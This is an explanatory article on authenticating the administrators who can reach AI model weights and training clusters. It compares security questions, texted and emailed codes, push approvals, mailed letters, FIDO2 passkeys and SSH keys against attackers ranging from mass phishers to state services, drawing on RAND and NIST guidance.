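# Authenticating the Administrators Who Control AI Model Weights and Training Clusters

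## What an administrator's account protects and how a login works

Authentication checks whether the person using an account is the person it belongs to. It matters most for administrators, whose accounts can grant access, change security settings, or read and copy what an organisation stores. At a company that develops artificial intelligence, the stored data includes model weights, and the settings govern the clusters of machines that train the models. In an account takeover, someone gains control of an account issued to someone else. The intruder can then do whatever the account allows, without breaking any encryption.

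### Weights, and where the copies are

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes, and anyone with a copy can run the model without its developer. RAND (2024), a US research organisation that interviewed 32 security and AI experts about the theft of weights, focused on them because they are the product of the data, algorithms and computing that make a model expensive. It cited training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. RAND estimated that running a stolen copy costs far less, under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). The thief also needs the model's architecture, the plan of how its parts fit together, but that contains much less information and is harder to keep secret.

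A thief who runs the model privately escapes the developer's monitoring and usage limits. Thiergart (2025), co-leader of an industry task force on protecting AI data centres, pointed out in the talk *Security* that the thief can also strip out the safety training.

A model's weights rarely exist in just one copy. RAND considered five environments that need protection: the training cluster, the research environment where staff adjust trained models, the servers for the company's own use, the production servers that handle customers' requests, and the premises of other organisations that run the model themselves. Training also produces checkpoints (snapshots of the weights at intermediate stages), backup systems make duplicates, and a researcher may make a temporary copy and forget about it. The security team may not know about these copies. Thiergart said in May 2025 that some weights were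 still on researchers' laptops, though she expected developers to increasingly confine them to data centres.

Most people who work with a model only send it inputs and receive outputs, so they don't need to read the weights. In principle, only a few accounts need to be able to copy the weights file, but more accounts may be able to act as one of them.

### The accounts that can reach them

Administrators mostly work through the control plane, the management systems that create machines, schedule jobs, hand out keys and set permissions. Companies divide these duties differently, and in a small company one person may handle several of them.

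| Account | Ordinary work | What a hijacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud administrator | Creates machines and storage, sets permissions | The power to give some account the right to read stored weights |
| Cluster operator | Schedules training jobs, repairs machines | Jobs that load weights, and control over jobs already running |
| Manager of encryption keys | Decides which accounts and programs may decrypt | A way to make an encrypted copy readable |
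| Administrator of the identity provider | Runs the central service that logs staff in and vouches for them to other systems | The power to register a new login method for a colleague |
| Help-desk staff | Restore access for colleagues who have lost a password, phone or key | Other people's accounts, including perhaps those above |

The last row is the easiest to overlook. A help-desk worker who has no permission to open files containing weights may still be able to reset the login of someone who does. An inventory of people with access to weights is incomplete if it omits those who can reset these logins, and it probably misses many people.

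RAND's interviewees also said that even where a company has several layers of access control and encryption, some people may hold "break glass" access for emergencies, administration or legal compliance, sometimes to all the relevant encryption keys. Some of these people work in legal departments. RAND was particularly concerned about this access because it bypasses many of the other defences and some of the people who hold it know little about technology.

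### One login, from the first day to the lost key

The *SP 800-63 Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), supply much of the vocabulary for logins. NIST published this fourth revision in July 2025, after two public drafts and nearly 6,000 comments. The guidelines are written for US government services, so their terms fit a private company only roughly, but the stages of a login are much the same.

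A cluster operator has no account on her first day, and the company must confirm that she is the person it hired. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) describe this step, identity proofing, as an applicant providing evidence of who she is. The company then creates an account and registers one or more authenticators to it. NIST calls this registration "binding". At each login, she proves that she knows or has an authenticator, such as a password, a phone or a security key (a small hardware device that holds a private key and signs login challenges).

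Once an administrator has enrolled, each login relies on authentication, which *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Choong and colleagues) defines as establishing that a claimant is a subscriber whom the service already knows. Identity proofing compares a person with outside evidence such as documents and records, while authentication compares the person logging in with whoever enrolled. Authentication can therefore work perfectly even if an impostor enrolled under a false name, because every later login will correctly recognise the impostor as the person who enrolled.

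Enrolment is therefore the first point of entry for an attacker. NIST's *B.5 Authenticator Lifecycle Management*, guidance to the previous revision, stresses that binding an authenticator to an account should be closely tied to proofing the person's identity. If the company checks a passport on Monday and sends out a security key on Thursday, the key may reach someone other than the person it checked.

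**Authentication.** NIST's *Digital Identity Model* distinguishes three kinds of authentication factor, usually described as something you know (a password), something you have (a phone or security key) and something you are (a fingerprint or face). Multi-factor authentication requires at least two different kinds. A password and a PIN count as only one factor because both are things you know. NIST allows biometrics only in combination with a physical authenticator.

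Some authentication methods are weaker than their labels suggest. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* classifies a printed list of one-time codes, a phone that receives codes and a device that generates them as "something you have". But the user often proves possession by typing in a short number, which she can type into the wrong site or read out to the wrong person. NIST doesn't count any of the three as phishing-resistant, a term for methods whose proof works only at the genuine site. Preset answers to personal questions are "something you know". According to NIST's *Change Log*, an earlier revision dropped them as a separate type because they are special cases of passwords, and often very weak ones.

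In most large organisations, the operator logs in to the cluster through the identity provider. She authenticates to the provider, which then sends the cluster's console a signed statement, called an assertion, that she has done so. An impostor can attack this exchange by posing as the operator to the identity provider, or as the identity provider to the operator. A phisher poses as the identity provider, usually so that he can then pose as the operator.

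After an administrator logs in, the system issues a session token, typically a browser cookie, and accepts it so that she doesn't have to log in again for every action. NIST's *Session Management* requires the token's secret to be at least 64 bits long and to come from an approved random generator, which makes guessing it impractical. Stealing a token is easier, because ordinary tokens are bearer tokens, which the service accepts from any software that presents them. Malware that copies one from the administrator's laptop can therefore use her session without her password or key.

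NIST's *B.6 Session Management*, also written for the previous revision, states that a session secret is only one factor even when the login required two. NIST relied on short lifetimes and protected connections to limit the risk. Newer designs require the browser to prove that it holds a secret without sending it, which makes a copied token much less useful. In 2025, NIST still described one such specification as emerging.

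The identity provider and the cluster console keep separate sessions, and closing one does not close the other. When the console's session expires, the console may obtain a fresh assertion from the identity provider without asking the operator to log in again. Access tokens, which let a program act on her behalf, can stay valid long after she logs out. If a security team discovers a takeover and changes only the password, the intruder may still have access.

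Forging an assertion is harder than stealing a token but does more damage, because anyone who controls an identity provider's signing keys can forge assertions for accounts they have never logged in to. NIST's draft *Protecting Tokens and Assertions* (December 2025) addresses forgery, theft and misuse for federal agencies and cloud providers.

**Permission and action.** When the operator asks to restart a training job, the control plane checks what her account may do, then allows or refuses the request. This check doesn't verify who is using the account, so an impostor with a valid session has the operator's permissions, and the log records the impostor's actions under her name. Narrow permissions can still limit the damage, as can requiring fresh authentication before sensitive actions or using multi-party authorization, which requires two or more people to approve such actions. RAND warns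 that systems with multi-party authorization commonly keep a way to bypass it in urgent cases.

**Recovery.** Some months later the administrator loses her security key. The system can no longer verify her identity, so someone has to establish who she is again, probably while she waits to get back to work. NIST allows a recovery code she saved earlier, a code sent to an address on record or to a trusted contact, or a repeat of part of the identity proofing. It also allows other methods, such as a conversation with a service agent, if the organisation has analysed the risk. NIST's older guidance called recovery a common weak point. RAND similarly observes that organisations tend to neglect alternative login paths, though these need not be less secure than the main one.

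Account recovery attracts impostors because whoever completes it binds a new authenticator to the account. An impostor can bind an excellent security key, and every later login will then be cryptographically sound even though the wrong person is logging in.

An impostor can achieve the same effect without waiting for the user to lose an authenticator, by adding a second one or changing the registered phone number. For this reason, NIST treats a change of number as binding a new authenticator. It requires the user to authenticate first, at a strength that depends on the account and the new authenticator. It also requires a notice to the user through a separate channel, though the notice helps only if she reads it in time.

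### From a hijacked account to the weights or the training run

Stealing model weights through an account takes four basic steps. The impostor first takes over an account, which may have few privileges. They then either gain access to an account that can read the weights or grant that right to the account they already control. The storage system serves them the files as it would any authorised user. Finally, they must get the copy out of the company's network. RAND therefore treats hijacked credentials as sometimes the whole attack and sometimes a step towards a more advanced one.

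The size of the files makes no difference at the first three steps, but it helps defenders somewhat at the last. RAND assumes that terabytes are easier to monitor or hold back than a small secret.

With encryption at rest, the company stores the weights in scrambled form and keeps the decryption key in a separate key management system. This works well against someone who steals a disk, finds a discarded drive or copies the files without access to the key. But the company has to use its weights, so it must entitle some accounts and programs to decrypt them, and an attacker who hijacks one of those accounts can open the files immediately. RAND makes a parallel argument about physical access, that encryption alone does not suffice because an intruder who plants a device can wait until a legitimate user unlocks the data.

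The second kind of harm is sabotage. An impostor with a cluster operator's permissions could halt a training run or delete the checkpoints needed to restart it. An impostor with access to the data or the configuration could alter what the model learns, and the developer might not notice for some time. Sabotage does not require sending large amounts of data out of the building, so limits on outgoing traffic do not prevent it.

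The evidence on this second chain is thinner. RAND studied only theft, not the integrity or availability of models. Thiergart argued that sabotage deserves more attention because covert interference with data or models could waste a developer's resources, and because rivals' incentives to interfere would grow steeply once AI systems do much of AI research. She acknowledged that nobody knows how long a sabotaged developer would need to recover. Her argument rests on strategic reasoning rather than any recorded attack of this kind. Still, an intruder who has hijacked an operator's account is a short step from halting a job, and it is hard to see why that would be more difficult than theft.

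### Four attackers

RAND ranks attackers by resources, from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable states, and each class has all the capabilities of the classes below it. The ranking leaves out what the attacker knows about the administrator, which also matters when judging an identity check and does not always increase with budget. Four cases seem worth distinguishing.

*A stranger working at scale* knows almost nothing about any one victim. They send the same phishing message to thousands of people, or try common and leaked passwords on thousands of accounts, and get into whichever accounts they can. RAND considers such campaigns extremely easy, even for amateurs, and still very effective where an organisation has no system-level defences.

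*A stranger who researches one person* picks an administrator and collects what public records, social media and old data breaches reveal about them. A check that relies on personal facts is much weaker against this attacker, who has deliberately gathered those facts. RAND judged in 2024 that a tailored approach needed only minimal investment per target and that language models were already automating it. If so, the difference between this attacker and the first is shrinking, and defenders should not count on being too obscure to research.

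*An acquaintance or colleague* may need no research. A former partner may know the answers to personal questions and be able to collect the post or answer the phone. A colleague also knows the company's procedures, including what the help desk asks and who is on holiday. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. RAND put disgruntled employees in the same class as criminal syndicates because robust defence against either costs about the same. Measures that restrain a real insider also restrain an outsider posing as one.

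*A state service* can do all of this and can also tap communications, recruit or threaten staff, and put legal pressure on suppliers. An organisation whose own government is the adversary has a much harder task. RAND's experts disagreed far more about the capabilities of states than about those of lesser attackers, so estimates of state capabilities deserve less confidence. Authentication also can't prevent some state attacks, such as coercing the real administrator, because even a perfect login system only confirms her identity.

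In May 2025, Thiergart guessed that most frontier AI laboratories had nearly finished securing themselves against opportunistic professionals and were moving on to defenses against syndicates and insiders, though some were well behind. She noted that none of this is publicly stated.

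## What questions, codes and letters can prove

An administrator without a security key can use older methods to show who she is, such as answering questions about herself, entering a code sent to her phone or inbox, or waiting for a letter. Each method depends on nobody else knowing the answer or receiving the code, and on her not passing it on to the wrong person. How good the method is depends mostly on how well those assumptions hold for her in particular.

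Companies often keep these methods only as a fallback for people who can't log in normally. This restriction adds less security than it seems to. *SoK*, a survey of web authentication by Blessing, Anderson and colleagues (2024), treats login and recovery together because an attacker sees no distinction between them. It also considers it unavoidable that whatever makes recovery easier for the user makes it easier for an attacker.

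### Personal questions

A knowledge-based check tests identity by asking for personal facts. Some services store answers the user gives when she enrols, then check whether she can repeat them later. Others draw their questions from existing records. The service, or a data company working for it, looks up facts such as a former address or the lender behind an old loan and asks her to supply them. A help desk does much the same with the personnel file when it asks for an employee number, a start date or a manager's name.

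Users have some control over preset answers because they can lie. If a user gives a random string as her mother's maiden name and keeps it in a password manager, researching her family won't reveal it. Most people's false answers are weaker than that. *Secrets, Lies, and Account Recovery* (Bonneau, Caron and colleagues, 2015) found that untruthful answers were a significant cause of the weakness of personal questions at Google. *Web password recovery* (Al Maqbali and Mitchell, 2018) adds that users forget their false answers, and sometimes their true ones, such as which of several pets they named. Many sites also ask the same questions, so a dishonest site can collect its users' answers and use them to impersonate those users elsewhere.

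An administrator can't set false answers in advance to security questions drawn from records. Anyone with a copy of the records can answer as well as she can, and after a leak she can't change her former address as she would a password. If the records list a street where she never lived, an impostor who has them will give the expected answer and she won't.

### Guessing, with and without a file

Bonneau, Just and Matthews, in *What's in a Name?*, worked out how to measure the strength of such questions. They distinguished a statistical attacker, who understands the question but knows nothing about the account holder, from one who researches his target first. (They also considered a blind attacker, who doesn't even understand the question.) The statistical attacker lists the possible answers from the most common to the least, with probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, and tries them in that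 order. If the service allows k tries, his chance of success is

S(k) = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ

The attacker never reaches the answers further down the list, so they don't affect safety. The total number of possible answers is therefore a poor guide to safety, and so is Shannon entropy, the standard measure of average uncertainty. If half of all users give the same answer and the other half are spread evenly over billions of others, the entropy is high, but an attacker can still open half the accounts with one guess per account.

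Real names are also unevenly distributed, though less so. Measured by Shannon entropy, American surnames in the data that Bonneau and colleagues collected are about as uncertain as a random pick from 30,000 names. But an attacker with three guesses has a 2% chance of success, the same as if he were guessing among about 150 equally likely names. For South Korean surnames, his chance is nearly one in two. The researchers estimated that, for most kinds of name and place, three guesses per account would open roughly one account in 80. This figure is approximate because they worked from censuses, pet registers and social-network profiles, not from answers that people had given to a live service.

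That figure also assumes that attackers know nothing about their victims. If an attacker has researched the administrator, security depends on how uncertain the answer remains given what he has learned. The formula stays the same, but each p becomes the probability of an answer given that research, and the attacker ranks the answers again using the new probabilities. Even slight knowledge helps him. Bonneau and colleagues calculated that knowing a target's ethnic background may roughly double a guesser's efficiency with names. If the research contains the answer, S(1) is close to 1, however many answers were possible at the start.

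An attacker's file on an administrator can contain mistakes. *Quantifying Leakage in the Presence of Unreliable Sources of Information* (Hamadou, Palamidessi and Sassone, 2016) separates what an attacker believes from what is true. He guesses the answer he thinks most likely, but his chance of success is the real probability of that answer, which may be low if his source was out of date or the administrator had posted something false. Stale data therefore protects her a little, as long as he can't tell which parts are stale. For a similar reason, NIST requires identity services to prevent unsuccessful applicants from working out which of their details matched official records. If a help-desk worker tells a caller that the date of birth matched but the address didn't, the caller learns which detail to correct.

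An example with invented figures shows how much the file matters. Suppose a help desk asks three independent questions. A stranger who gets each one right with probability 0.2 passes with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008. An attacker whose file supplies each answer with probability 0.9 passes with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, so he is about 91 times as likely to get through.

Adding questions works very well against a stranger. Against an attacker who has a file on the administrator, it works slowly, and only if the answers come from unrelated sources. Often they don't, because one leaked personnel record may hold all of them. Suppose the attacker has a complete file on 60% of his targets and nothing on the rest, whom he can only impersonate as a stranger would. His chance of passing n questions is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2ⁿ, which never falls below 0.6. Each extra question also gives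 the real administrator another chance to answer wrongly. The last column of the table assumes that she answers each question correctly with probability 0.95.

| Questions | Stranger | File supplies each answer with probability 0.9 | Complete file on 60% of targets | Real administrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.729 | 0.603 | 0.857 |
| 5 | 0.0003 | 0.590 | 0.600 | 0.774 |
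| 10 | 0.0000001 | 0.349 | 0.600 | 0.599 |

By the tenth question, the real administrator passes no more often than an impostor who has complete files on 60% of his targets.

With the same invented figures, the real administrator gets all three answers right about 107 times as often as a stranger, so a pass is good evidence that the caller isn't a stranger. But she passes only about 1.2 times as often as the attacker whose file supplies each answer with probability 0.9, so a pass does almost nothing to rule out that attacker.

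Better questions can still fail against attackers who know or research the user. Bonneau and colleagues suggested that services refuse some of the most common answers at enrolment. They calculated that refusing a tenth of all surnames given would cut an attacker's chance of success in three guesses about twelvefold, though the service would have to reject "Smith" 94% of the time. This would not hinder an attacker who had looked up the surname. *Geographical Security Questions for Fallback Authentication* (Addas, Thorpe and Salehi-Abari, 2019) tested a phone app that recorded where users went and later asked them to mark on a map where they had been at given times. There were about 2⁹⁴ possible combinations of answers, far too many to guess, but the system still failed to resist people who knew the user, because they could predict where the user would be.

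Public information about an administrator weakens these checks because it may include the answers. A conference biography may name her university and home town, and public birth and marriage records may reveal her mother's maiden name. Recovery pages can also leak information. *Personal Information Leakage During Password Recovery of Internet Services* (Guri, Shemer and colleagues, 2016) found that several large services showed parts of a user's phone number or email address to anyone who started a recovery. Someone senior enough to control model weights is probably easier to research than an average user, though she may also be more careful about what she publishes.

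The best argument for personal questions is that they cost almost nothing, work over any telephone and need no device. Someone who has lost their bag, phone and keys can still answer them. That matters a great deal to a public service whose users never visit an office, but less to an employer, since, as Al Maqbali and Mitchell remark, an office worker who forgets a password can go and see the system administrator. NIST bars knowledge-based checks for verifying identity but lets services use them to look for fraud. That seems about right, because a wrong answer can justify caution even where a correct one is no reason to proceed.

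### Codes sent to a phone or inbox

An out-of-band code is a short-lived secret that a service sends over a second channel, such as a text message or phone call, for the user to type into the login page. The service creates the code only minutes before the user enters it, so nobody can look it up in an older file.

The code is also hard to guess. NIST requires at least six random digits, and the code works only once and expires within ten minutes. Ten guesses at a six-digit code have a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. Even 100 guesses, NIST's upper limit on consecutive failures, have a 1 in 10,000 chance. NIST also requires the count of failures to carry over when the service sends a new code. Otherwise, an attacker could keep requesting codes and guessing indefinitely.

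A relay attack makes these calculations irrelevant because the attacker doesn't have to guess the code. He lures the administrator to a fake site, or persuades her to read the code out over the phone, and immediately passes what she supplies to the real site. The real site receives the correct password and code within the time limit. A longer code would not prevent this. According to NIST, the weakness comes from manual entry, because nothing ties a code copied by hand to the session the administrator believes she is logging in to.

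A correct code shows that someone with access to the channel supplied it in the last few minutes, though they may have given it to the wrong person. The number of people with access varies by channel.

**Text messages.** A text message is sent to a phone number, which the operator's records link to a SIM card, the chip that identifies a subscriber to the network. Operators must be able to change that link because customers lose their phones. In a SIM swap, an attacker gets the operator to link the victim's number to his own SIM card, typically by deceiving or bribing its staff. He then receives the victim's calls and messages, and the victim's phone loses service. Transferring the number to a different operator has the same effect.

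A company that sends login codes by text message relies partly on the phone operator's shops and call centres for its security. If their staff identify callers by personal questions, the code is only as secure as those questions, which an attacker may be able to answer from the administrator's public profile. NIST advises services to check for a recent SIM change or number transfer before sending a code, which helps if the operator shares that information promptly.

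An attacker can also read messages without moving the number. Addas and colleagues list weaknesses in the protocols that phone operators use among themselves, equipment that imitates a phone mast, and malicious apps with permission to read a user's messages. Interception in the network usually takes more skill or better connections than a SIM swap, so a state service is more likely to be responsible than an amateur. Interception is also harder to notice, because the victim's phone keeps working.

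**Voice calls.** A call can deliver the same kind of code to the same number, and a SIM swap also diverts it. Calls have the advantage of working on landlines and for people who can't read a screen. In an office, though, a colleague may answer the phone and hear the code.

**Email.** An email inbox used as a second channel is itself an account with a login. NIST forbids email for out-of-band authentication but permits recovery codes by email, and sites mostly use email for recovery. Al Maqbali and Mitchell cite a survey in which 92% of 138 websites relied on email to restore lost passwords. Whoever controls the inbox can reset every account that relies on it for recovery, which is why Addas and colleagues call it a point of attack for all of them.

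An email account also needs a recovery method. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Evaluating statistical attacks on personal knowledge questions*, a blog post about the research on guessing names, explained that websites relied on email and email providers relied on personal questions, so most of the web was no more secure than those questions. Providers have since added other methods, but the same reasoning applies whenever one check can be reset through another. If a text message is enough to reset the inbox, a company that demands both an emailed code and a texted code has only one check. Multiplying the probabilities that an attacker passes each one is the same mistake as treating answers from a complete file as separate lucky guesses.

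An administrator's work inbox usually sits behind the same identity provider as the company's other systems, so she can't read an emailed code when she is locked out, but an intruder who has taken over her session can. Sending the code to a private inbox avoids this problem, but the company has no control over how well she protects that inbox.

An attacker can use a public profile to choose whose phone number or inbox to target and to impersonate a colleague more convincingly, though it doesn't help anyone guess a code. Work email addresses usually follow a pattern, so an administrator's is easy to work out.

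Codes sent by text or email still have serious advantages. They reach nearly everyone, cost little and require no new equipment. They also stop an attacker who has only a leaked password and is trying it on thousands of accounts, so a company that removes them without a replacement makes that attack easier. Users also manage codes better than personal questions. Addas and colleagues collected earlier research that found failure rates of 39% for questions, 25% for email resets and 19% for text messages, though the comparison is rough because the studies differed.

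### Push approvals and app codes

With push approval, the service sends a request to an app on the administrator's phone, and she taps to approve it instead of typing a code. The app identifies itself with its own key, so moving her phone number to another SIM card doesn't divert the request. That protection is lost if the company lets people set up the app on a new phone using only a texted code.

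The weakness is that an approval request appears whenever anybody enters the administrator's password, and she has to decide whether she caused it. An attacker who knows the password can keep sending requests until she approves one by mistake or just to make them stop. If she had a 0.02 probability of wrongly approving each request (again, an invented figure), the chance of at least one approval over 30 requests would be 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. This assumes the requests are independent, but in reality she may grow careless from annoyance, or may realise what is happening and call the security team. The attacker can make as many attempts as he likes unless the service sets a limit, which NIST recommends.

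NIST no longer accepts designs in which the user only compares two numbers and taps to approve, because people tap without comparing. The user now has to transfer a secret from one device to the other, for instance by typing into the app a number shown on the login page. Picking the number from a short list doesn't count, since a careless user will sometimes pick the right one by luck. Typing a number largely prevents accidental approvals, but it doesn't stop a relay attack, because a fake site can display the number the real site has just issued.

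An authenticator app generates codes on the administrator's device, so they don't have to be sent to her as texted codes do. When she enrols, the service and her app store the same secret key. To produce a code, the app combines the key with the current time in a cryptographic function and shortens the result, often to six digits. The service makes the same calculation and checks that its result matches the code she enters. NIST requires time-based codes to change at least once every two minutes.

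The app receives no message that an attacker could divert or intercept, so a SIM swap doesn't help him. It also works in a data hall with no phone signal. But the service has to hold a copy of every user's key, and an intruder who steals those keys can generate everyone's codes until the company replaces the keys. Texted codes don't carry this risk because the service creates each one afresh.

The administrator can still type an app code into a false site, so the relay attack works as before. But each code works only once, so if she retries it at the real site after an impostor has used it, the service will reject it. NIST lets services warn her then that an attacker may have logged in first.

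An administrator's public profile is less useful to an attacker against push approvals and app codes than against methods that depend on her phone number, because there is no phone company employee for him to persuade. It can still help him write a believable message that leads her to a false site. For an organisation that has phones but no security keys, app codes are probably the best of the typed methods, because they cost nothing per login and don't involve the phone company. Push approval with a typed number is a reasonable alternative for staff who find codes tiresome.

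### Letters

With mailed verification, an organisation posts a code or letter to an address on record, and the recipient enters or returns it. This shows that someone had access to the post at that address while the code was valid. NIST allows a mailed code to remain valid for 21 days for addresses in the contiguous United States and 30 days elsewhere, compared with 24 hours for a code sent by email and ten minutes for one sent by phone. *Verify your address by mail*, a help page for a US government login, describes a letter option for people who can't verify by phone. The letter goes out three to seven business days after the request.

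During those weeks, someone other than the administrator may get the code. A partner or flatmate can open the envelope, and a thief can take it from the letterbox. If the administrator has moved without telling the personnel department, the letter goes to the new tenant. An attacker may also change the address on record, or have her post forwarded, before he asks for the letter. The organisation should therefore take the address from records that predate the request, and check a change of address about as carefully as the request itself. NIST suggests looking out for virtual post-office boxes and other signs of a risky address.

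An administrator's public profile only somewhat weakens verification by mail. Property registers and old directories may reveal a home address, but an attacker still needs someone at the address to collect the letter, or control of the address record. That deters most strangers who work at scale or from abroad.

A reply to a letter is good evidence that somebody can receive post at an address, which may be what a bank or public agency needs to know. An administrator's login has to link the person at the keyboard to the one who enrolled, and her address has little bearing on that. Letters are also slow, and an operator can't wait a week for one when a training run fails overnight. A company that insisted on letters would soon create a quicker way round them, which attackers would use. Post is more practical for delivering a printed list of single-use codes in advance, which NIST permits, because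 the administrator can wait for the list while her normal login still works.

Mailed verification is worth keeping mainly because it costs little, requires no phone or computer to receive, and reaches people whom other methods exclude. A letter can also warn an administrator whose phone number and inbox have been taken over, since an impostor can delete electronic warnings as they arrive but can't so easily stop the mail. NIST requires a service to notify the person after a successful identity check, normally at a validated postal address or phone number, and to explain how to object if she had no part in it.

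A letter warning an administrator of an account change can prevent harm only if the company delays the change long enough for her to object. If a new authenticator works immediately, she may read the warning days after the weights have been stolen. If the company holds the change for ten days and the letter takes four, she has six days to open it and object, provided she isn't away. If the change is to her address, the company has to send the warning to the old one. A ten-day hold would be tolerable for a rarely used emergency account, but hardly for an operator who has lost her only key and is needed at work that afternoon.

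## How cryptographic login works and where it can still fail

In a cryptographic login, the administrator hands over nothing reusable, whereas questions, codes and letters rely on something another person could supply in her place. Her authenticator signs messages with a private key it holds. The service holds the matching public key, which can check a signature but can't make one.

The usual standard for cryptographic login on the web is FIDO2, which an industry body called the FIDO Alliance maintains. It has two parts. WebAuthn covers the exchange between the server and the browser, and the Client to Authenticator Protocol (CTAP) covers the exchange between the browser and an authenticator such as a security key. A passkey is a FIDO login credential.

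### Registration and login, step by step

When an administrator registers a security key, the server sends her browser a random number, called a challenge, and the site's identity, which is a domain name such as lab.example. The browser checks that the page making the request belongs to that domain and passes the request to the device. She touches the device and enters its PIN, and the device makes a new key pair for only this site and account. It keeps the private key, records the site identity with it, and returns the public key, which the server stores under her account.

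FIDO2 registration does not establish that the right person is registering. *Provable Security Analysis of FIDO2*, by Barbosa, Boldyreva and colleagues, assumes that some earlier form of authentication has confirmed this.

A later login goes as follows.

1. The server creates a fresh challenge, good for one use, and sends it to the browser.
2. The browser writes a short record containing the challenge, the type of request and the origin, which is the address of the page that made the request. It then computes the record's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the record changes.
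3. The authenticator finds the private key registered for that site identity and waits for a gesture. A touch shows that somebody is there. A PIN, fingerprint or face is evidence that it is the owner, and the authenticator checks it locally, so it never reaches the server.
4. The authenticator signs the hash together with some data of its own, and the browser returns the result.
5. The server checks the signature and the contents.

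If C is the browser's record, H the hash function, A the authenticator's own data and sk the private key, the signature is

σ = Sign(sk, A ‖ H(C))

where ‖ means that one string follows the other. A contains a hash of the site identity, a flag for the touch, a flag for the PIN or biometric, and a counter that can reveal a cloned device. The server uses the public key to verify σ. It must also confirm that C contains the challenge it issued for this login and its own origin, and that the flags meet its policy. Grafnetter (2026), in *Pass-the-Passkey Family of Attacks*, counts 25 steps in the standard's procedure for checking a login, and stresses that several of the most important defences against reuse work only if the server carries them out.

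This calculation uses no facts about the administrator, so researching her doesn't help an attacker here. A thief who copies the server's database gets public keys, which can't be used to log in. This is an improvement on authenticator apps, whose secrets the service has to store.

### A relay attempt, worked through

Suppose the real login page is at login.lab.example and an attacker has lured the administrator to login-lab.example. The attacker's server simultaneously starts a login at the real site and receives a genuine challenge. If the site used six-digit codes instead, the attacker would only have to capture the code the administrator typed and relay it to the real site.

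His page passes the genuine challenge to her browser and requests a signature for lab.example. The browser refuses because that domain doesn't match the page's address. If the page instead requests a signature for login-lab.example, her authenticator has no key for that site. Neither outcome depends on her noticing that the page is fake.

If the attacker had earlier persuaded her to register at his site, her authenticator has a key for that site and uses it to sign the real site's challenge. The real site checks the signature against the public key it has on file, which belongs to a different key pair, so the check fails.

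The attack would still fail if a faulty authenticator used the same private key for every site. The signature would then verify, but the browser's record would give the origin as login-lab.example, so the real server would reject the login. If the attacker changed the origin in the record to the real address, H(C) would change and the signature would no longer verify. The attacker would need the private key to make a new one.

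The protection depends on the browser recording the origin correctly and the server comparing that origin with its own. The one deliberate exception is that a site can publish a fixed list of related domains that may use the same passkey, which is safe as long as the organisation controls every domain on the list.

### Where the private key lives

The signature works the same way wherever the private key is, but the ways of stealing the key differ a good deal.

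| Authenticator | Where the private key lives | Can someone copy it? | What the server can learn about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security key | A chip in a separate device | Only through a hardware flaw | Make and model, if the server demands attestation |
| Smart card with certificate | A chip in the card | Only through a hardware flaw | The holder's name, on the word of whoever issued the certificate |
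| Device-bound passkey on a laptop or phone | Normally that machine's security chip | Not by design, though malware may be able to use it in place | Make, where the platform offers attestation |
| Synced passkey | Several devices, with an encrypted copy in a provider's cloud | Yes, since syncing is copying | Usually little |

Smart cards use an older design than FIDO2. The employer's certificate authority signs a certificate stating that a given public key belongs to a given employee. During login, the card signs data from that encrypted connection, so a false site can't reuse the signature on its own connection to the real site. A company with thousands of staff can issue and revoke certificates centrally, but anyone who takes over the certificate authority can issue a certificate in an administrator's name without touching her card.

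Attestation is a signed statement of the authenticator's make, which the device can supply at registration. It lets a company refuse keys from unapproved products or from software that imitates hardware. Manufacturers usually put the same attestation key in a large batch of devices so that websites can't track individual owners. Attestation therefore shows what kind of device registered but not whose it is, so an attacker who buys the approved model will pass this check.

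Synced passkeys exist because people lose phones. But according to Blessing and colleagues, a synced passkey is in practice only as secure as the cloud account, whereas a device-bound passkey is as secure as the device. *Device-Bound vs. Synced Credentials* (2025) adds that a synced passkey can't stay isolated in secure hardware, so malware has a better chance of stealing it from memory. It also found providers that require only a master password to release both the account and the stored passkeys. If an administrator syncs a work passkey to a personal account with such a provider, access to the cluster depends on a password again.

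NIST's highest assurance level requires phishing-resistant authentication with a private key that nobody can export, which excludes synced passkeys. The level below only requires services to offer a phishing-resistant option. The higher level seems clearly right for the few people who can read weights or change permissions. Each of them needs a second registered key, kept somewhere safe, so that losing one is only an inconvenience.

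### Command lines and SSH

Administrators do much of their work on a cluster from a command line, usually over SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote machines. SSH has long used key pairs, but the private key is typically a file on the administrator's laptop that malware can copy. Since 2020, OpenSSH, the most common version, has also accepted keys held in FIDO security keys, which are physical devices. The file on the laptop then works only when the device is present. By default, the administrator has to touch the device at each login, and the server can also require a PIN.

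In SSH, the signature covers an identifier for the connection rather than a web address. Both ends derive this identifier from their initial key exchange. If an impostor machine forwards the signature to the real one, the identifiers differ and the real machine rejects it. Some administrators also let a remote machine request signatures from their laptop so that they can log in from it to other machines. An intruder on the remote machine can then request signatures too, and the only safeguard is that the administrator must approve them by touch.

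Large clusters often use temporary SSH certificates. The administrator logs in to the identity provider in her browser with a security key, and an internal authority then certifies a temporary SSH key for, say, eight hours. Every machine accepts certificates from that authority, so nobody has to maintain a list of keys on each one. However, the private key may be stored on her laptop in a form that an attacker could copy and use until the certificate expires. Command-line tools for the control plane have a similar weakness because they commonly save an access token to disk after a browser login.

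### What the proofs cover

Cryptographers have analysed FIDO2 by defining what counts as breaking a login, then showing that anyone who could do so could also break a standard cryptographic assumption. *Provable Security Analysis of FIDO2*, by Barbosa and colleagues, applies this method, called reduction, to WebAuthn. Its security definition requires that whenever a login completes at the server, exactly one matching session has completed at the authenticator, and both trace back to the same registration. The paper proves that WebAuthn meets this definition if nobody can forge signatures or find two inputs with the same hash.

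They could prove much less about CTAP version 2.0, which carries the PIN from the computer to the security key. Of the four security definitions they considered, it met only the weakest, because neither side authenticates the other during the key exchange. The guarantee holds if no attacker actively interferes while the computer and the key set up their link, and if none of the computers linked to the key since it last powered up is compromised. They proposed a replacement that uses the PIN to secure the exchange.

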